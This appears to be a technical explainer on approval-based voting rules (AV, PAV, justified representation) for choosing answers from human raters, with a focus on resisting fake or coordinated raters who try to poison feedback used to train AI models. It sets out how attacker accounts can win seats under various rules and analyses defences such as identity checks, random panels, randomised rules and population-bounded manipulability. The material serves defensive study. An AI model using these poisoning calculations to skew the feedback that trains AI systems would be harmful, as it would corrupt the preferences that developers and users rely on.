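In *Properties of Local Search PAV*, Kraiczy and Elkind describe a student organisation with 200 members that can afford three magazine subscriptions. The same 102 students support three sports magazines, and 80 other students want *The New Yorker*. AV chooses the three sports magazines. PAV chooses two of them and *The New Yorker*, whose 80 supporters exceed the threshold of 67.

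If a publisher controls those 80 accounts instead and casts the same ballots, any rule that uses only the ballots has to treat the publisher as it would the sincere readers. The accounts win one seat under PAV and none under AV, whoever controls them.

*Safe Voting* (2020) uses the same reasoning to prove limits on voting rules when some voters are fake. Its proof constructs two populations that cast identical votes. In the second, fake voters cast some of the winning option's votes, and at least as many honest voters prefer the other option as prefer the winner. A rule that picks the right winner for the first population must therefore pick the wrong one for the second.

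AV is not secure, even though it does not guarantee seats to groups. Suppose there are five seats to fill, and 100 honest raters each approve one of 20 answers, with five supporters per answer. Six new accounts then approve the same five new answers. AV gives those accounts all five seats. PAV gives them one, because a second would add only three points to the score, while any of the honest raters' answers would add five.

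Something similar happened on EOS, a blockchain that uses AV to elect the operators who run it. Cevallos and Stewart quote a report that someone who controlled delegates representing 2.2% of stakeholders could at one point have halted the system.

They propose measuring this danger by the number of supporters behind each seat. For a committee W, the measure is the smallest value of

(number of raters who approve at least one member of A) / |A|

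over every non-empty group A of its members. If only attackers support some *r* members, the number of attackers must be at least *r* times this value.

In the opening example with 100 raters and three seats, the value is 22 for AV's committee and 33 for PAV's. It is 1 for CC's committee of *a*, *d* and *e*, because *e* has only one supporter.

Finding the committee with the highest value is NP-hard, and that committee may violate extended justified representation. Cevallos and Stewart offer a faster rule that satisfies proportional justified representation and achieves at least 1/3.15 of the highest value. Anyone can check its output quickly, even if an untrusted party ran the election.

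### Keeping false groups out

A developer cannot tell sincere groups from false ones by their ballots alone, and needs other information about the raters. Every way of getting that information can also exclude real minorities.

**Identity checks** limit each person to one account. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) judges such checks by their inclusion, equality, security and privacy. An attacker can still hire real people, but needs a new person for every vote. The checks also shut out people who have no documents or would be in danger if someone linked their opinions to their names.

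**Early registration** keeps out accounts that an attacker creates in response to a particular vote. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) describes fixing the list of eligible accounts before announcing the vote. It also describes a system that reveals its exact voting rules only after registration closes. Early registration also excludes genuine groups that hear about the vote late.

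**Deposits** make votes costly. The blockchain Polkadot weights each vote by the tokens behind it, so nobody gains influence by dividing tokens among many accounts. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (Boehmer, Brill and colleagues, 2023) collects 496 of its elections, each with 18,202 to 48,025 voters. The network can seize voters' tokens if an operator they supported breaks the rules. Weighting votes by deposit gives wealthy voters more influence, and seizing deposits requires a clear test of misconduct, which rarely exists for a misleading answer.

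*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) summarises work showing that requiring a suitable **supermajority** stops fake voters from changing the status quo against the will of genuine voters. Genuine voters can still change it as long as fake voters make up no more than a third of the electorate. A supermajority rule suits yes-or-no decisions, but a minority's preferred answer would never win under it.

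Random recruitment prevents attackers from choosing themselves as raters. Suppose a coordinated group makes up 10% of a population, and a developer draws 100 people at random to choose five answers. The chance that the panel includes at least 20 members of the group is about 0.2%. But a sincere minority that makes up 25% of the population has about a 10% chance of having fewer than 20 members on the panel.

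The panel need not be huge. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) proves that the number of random ballots needed to come close to EJR+ grows roughly with the square of the committee size. But the developer needs a list of the population to sample from, and the people who decline to take part may share opinions.

**Outlier removal** is the riskiest option for minorities, as it is for ensembles of reward models, because JR is meant to protect groups that agree with nobody else. Suppose a filter discards every ballot that approves no popular answer. Attackers can pass it by approving one popular answer alongside *x*. If that answer has a seat, the attackers count as represented, and PAV guarantees *x* a seat only if they make up 40 of 100 raters instead of 20. The filter also doubles the number of raters a sincere minority needs.

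In deliberation, supporters of an answer must explain it to the other raters, which may expose a script or a false claim. Deliberation also favours confident speakers with time to spare. If the majority talks a minority out of its view, the final ballots will show a consensus that did not exist before the discussion.

### Limiting the influence of one ballot

A developer who cannot keep attackers out can try to limit what each one achieves. A rule that always returns a single committee must at some point switch abruptly from one committee to another. Kehne and colleagues instead choose the committee at random, with probabilities that change gradually as the ballots change.

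Even when the committee is drawn at random from all the representative ones, a single rater can greatly change an answer's chance of selection. Suppose there are 40 answers, and five groups of 20 raters each approve a different one. The only five-answer committee that satisfies EJR+ is the one with those five answers. If one rater withdraws an approval, that group has only 19 supporters, too few to guarantee its answer a place, and the probability of selecting that answer drops from 100% to about 3%.

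Their main rule, Softmax-GJCR, works through levels ℓ from *k* down to 1:

1. For each candidate not yet selected, it counts the supporters who have fewer than ℓ approved members so far.
2. Candidates with more than ℓ*n*/(*k* + 1) such supporters enter a lottery, in which the weights rise exponentially with the count.
3. If some candidate has at least ℓ*n*/*k*, the lottery always selects someone. Below that threshold, it may select nobody.
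4. The rule runs this lottery *k* times before moving to the next level.

Every committee the rule can produce satisfies EJR+. With 100 raters and five seats, a candidate can enter the last level's lottery with 17 unrepresented supporters, while a claim under JR requires 20. A group just below the JR threshold therefore has some chance of a seat.

Kehne and colleagues measure stability by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any outcome. If one rater rewrites a whole ballot, this distance is at most *k*³/*n* times a constant and some logarithmic factors. For 100 raters and five seats, *k*³/*n* is 1.25, so the bound guarantees nothing, since no probability can change by more than 1. Even without the constant and the logarithms, limiting each rater's effect to one percentage point would take 12,500 raters. If the rule only has to satisfy a slightly weaker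 version of EJR+, the bound improves to the order of *k*²/*n*.

These distances obey the triangle inequality, so if one ballot can change any probability by at most ε, then *g* coordinated raters can change it by at most *g*ε, however they plan their votes. The JR guarantee therefore limits how small ε can be. In the example with five groups of 20, JR gives each group its answer, and some other answer *x* has probability 0. If one group switches to *x*, JR raises that probability to 1. Twenty ballots produced this change, so at least one of them moved the probability by five percentage points or more. In general, ε cannot be smaller than *k*/*n*.

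Kehne and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for single added approvals. With 100 raters and five seats, their construction has six answers with 16 supporters each and four raters who approve nothing. At most five of the six answers can be seated, so at least one has at most a 5/6 chance of a seat. If the four remaining raters approve that answer, it has 20 supporters and JR guarantees it a seat. Together the four flips raise its chance by at least 1/6, so at least one of them raises it by at least 1/24, or about 4.2 percentage points.

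A randomised rule also gives a small attack some chance of success. If an attacker gives a harmful answer a 5% chance and the developer draws a fresh committee every week, the answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 weeks. If the developer draws once and keeps the result, the chance stays at 5%.

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one person's data. For committees, it compares the probability P of some outcome under one set of ballots with its probability P′ after one rater changes their ballot:

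P ≤ *e*^ε · P′ + δ.

The outcome can be any set of committees, such as all those that contain *x*. Privacy researchers use the inequality because it ensures that an observer who sees the committee learns little about any ballot. It also ensures that one ballot has little influence on the committee, as a defender against poisoning wants.

No rule that provides JR can satisfy the strictest version, which sets δ to zero. Under that version, an outcome with zero probability for one set of ballots must have zero probability for every other set, because zero times *e*^ε is still zero. But JR makes *x* certain for some sets of ballots and impossible for others.

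Kehne and colleagues prove that δ must be at least ε*e*^(−ε*n*/*k*). With five seats and ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 1.4% for 100 raters and two in ten billion for 1,000.

Their randomised version of PAV comes closest to this ideal. It chooses randomly among the committees that satisfy EJR+, using weights that rise exponentially with the PAV score. For 40 answers and five seats, the theorem guarantees ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million once there are about 37,000 raters. Apart from δ, one ballot can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.11. For ten coordinated raters, the limit is 2.7. JR does not guarantee a group a seat until it has 7,400 of the 37,000 raters, so there is a wide range of group sizes for which the theorem leaves a group's real influence unknown.

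### Adding and removing raters

Kehne and colleagues' bounds assume a fixed list of raters, whereas Kraiczy and Elkind study what happens when raters join or leave. Their rule is a local-search form of PAV. Like the Polis algorithm, it replaces one committee member at a time, and it stops when no replacement would raise the PAV score by at least a chosen threshold. The usual threshold, *n*/*k*², is small enough to guarantee extended justified representation.

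A smaller amount leaves some slack. If the rule stops at *n*/(*sk*²) for some *s* greater than 1, the committee keeps its guarantee after anyone adds or removes up to

(*s* − 1)*n* / (*s*(*k*² + 1))

raters. As *s* grows, this approaches *n*/(*k*² + 1), which is three raters for a panel of 100 and a committee of five, and 38 for a panel of 1,000.

The earlier limit for EJR+ was 39 flips for 1,000 raters, so adding a whole ballot does about as much damage to this guarantee as one flip. A new ballot raises the gain from any single replacement by at most one point, however many candidates it approves.

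The theorem also covers poisoning that has already happened. If three of the 100 accounts are fake, the committee still satisfies extended justified representation for the 97 honest raters. It may also include the attackers' candidate, because the theorem guarantees the honest groups' seats but doesn't restrict who fills the others. JR guarantees attackers a seat once they control 20 of the 100 accounts. If they control between four and 19, neither result determines the outcome.

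A drawback of local search is that it can stop at a committee even though a different one would give some raters more approved members and nobody fewer. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* gives a profile where this happens because no single replacement raises the PAV score.

### Raters who hide their approvals

Honest people with real accounts may also distort the result by voting strategically. Lackner and Skowron's *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting* gives an example in which six voters elect three candidates under PAV. Three voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, two approve *a*, *b* and *d*, and one approves *a*, *d*, *e* and *f*. TheKEY committee is *a*, *b* and *d*, which wins with 9⅔ points to 9½ for *a*, *b* and *c*. If one of the first three voters approves only *c*, then *a*, *b* and *c* win by 8⅔ to 8⅙, and that voter gets all three favourites.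 The voter relied on others to elect *a* and *b*, which researchers call free-riding.

Lackner and Skowron prove that, among rules that add up points from each ballot, AV is the only non-trivial one under which nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. Sinay and Gonen ask how many other ballots a voter must know to safely drop an approved candidate, meaning that doing so can help and can never backfire. Under PAV, knowing *n*/*k* ballots, rounded up, is enough. If that many other voters approve only *a*, then *a* is certain of a seat without the voter's approval.

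They also propose the *d*-RPAV family of rules, in which a voter's *j*th approved member is worth *d*/(*j* + *d* − 1) points. Setting *d* to 1 gives PAV, and larger values bring the rule closer to AV. The table applies their formulas to 100 raters and five seats.

| *d* | Points for the first three approved members | Group size that guarantees a seat | Known ballots with which dropping a candidate is never safe |
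|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 20 | Up to 15 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 40 | Up to 24 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 60 | Up to 29 |

Raising *d* from 1 to 2 doubles the number of hijacked accounts that guarantee an attacker a seat, and increases the number of new accounts that do so from 25 to 67. A sincere minority also has to be twice as large to be guaranteed a seat. In return, a strategic voter needs to know at least 25 other ballots before dropping a candidate can be safe, whereas 20 are enough under PAV.

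This kind of resistance is less relevant to poisoning than it may appear. The voter in Sinay and Gonen's analysis acts alone, only removes approvals, and refuses to take risks, whereas an attacker with 50 accounts may willingly take risks with all of them. AV removes every incentive to vote dishonestly, but an attacker who wants *x* to win can still approve *x*, which would not count as manipulation under any rule of this kind.

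### Limiting a group to its share of the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits what a whole group can gain. Its system chooses one response at random instead of a committee, using probabilities based on pairwise comparisons. A group is everyone who ranks the same response first, and *w* is its share of the raters. The paper's axiom of population-bounded manipulability requires that, even if the whole group lies about its other preferences, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that rises steadily with *w* and reaches 100% only when the group includes everyone.

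Pairwise data do not reveal *w*, but they do give an upper bound on it. For each response *i*, let *u*ᵢ be the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any of its comparisons. Everyone who ranks *i* first prefers it in every comparison, so their share is at most *u*ᵢ. The system makes each response's probability proportional to *u*ᵢ. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share *w* can then raise its favourite's probability to at most

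*u*/(*u* + 1 − *w*) ≤ (1 + *w*)/2,

where *u* is the value for its favourite. For a group with 20% of the raters, the general limit is 60%. If no more than 30% of raters prefer its favourite in the least favourable comparison, the limit falls to 27%.

The standard method of training on human feedback has no such limit. Unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model always gives whichever of two responses 51 of 100 raters prefer. If two of those 51 switch sides, the outcome reverses.

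Kim and colleagues compared the methods on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability of being chosen by an average of 6.1 percentage points under the standard method. The gain was 1.2 points under Nash learning, which looks for a model that no other model beats on average, and 0.09 points under a version of the new method that gives popular films extra weight. The basic version, to which the proof applies, chose less popular films than the standard method did. Its choices won 60% of comparisons with randomly chosen films, compared with 78% for the standard method's choices.

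The axiom takes the group's share as given, so it doesn't stop anyone from increasing that share with new accounts. If 25 accounts join 100 honest raters, their share is *w* = 20%, and a proportional system would show their favourite response 20% of the time.

### How these measures compare with the robustness radius

| Measure | Unit of attack | Cases considered | Does it cover coordinated raters? | Does it cover added raters? | Harm measured |
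|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | One flip | The most damaging flips in one given profile | Yes, but it counts their flips, not the raters | No | Any change to the set of winning committees |
| Supporters per seat (Cevallos and Stewart) | One rater's support | One given committee | Yes | Yes, if they are in the profile | Seats that few raters support |
| Stability of randomised rules (Kehne and colleagues) | One whole ballot | The worst profile | Yes, the bounds add up | No | Change in the probability of any outcome |
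| Slack in local-search PAV (Kraiczy and Elkind) | One added or removed rater | The worst profile | Yes | Yes | Loss of extended justified representation |
| Ballots needed for safe free-riding (Sinay and Gonen) | One ballot that the voter knows | The worst profile | No | No | Extra seats for a voter who hides approvals |
| Population-bounded manipulability (Kim and colleagues) | A group's share of the raters | The worst profile, plus average gains in tests | Yes, for one group | Only as part of the group's share | Probability of the group's favourite |

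Under any rule that provides JR, the rater radius is also at most *n*/*k*, rounded up. Some winning committee always leaves out at least one candidate, and *n*/*k* raters, rounded up, can force that candidate onto every winning committee by approving only that candidate.

If all 100 raters approve the same five answers for five seats, the rater radius is 50 under AV and at most 20 under PAV. A developer who picks the rule with the largest radius will therefore tend to pick one that guarantees less to minorities.
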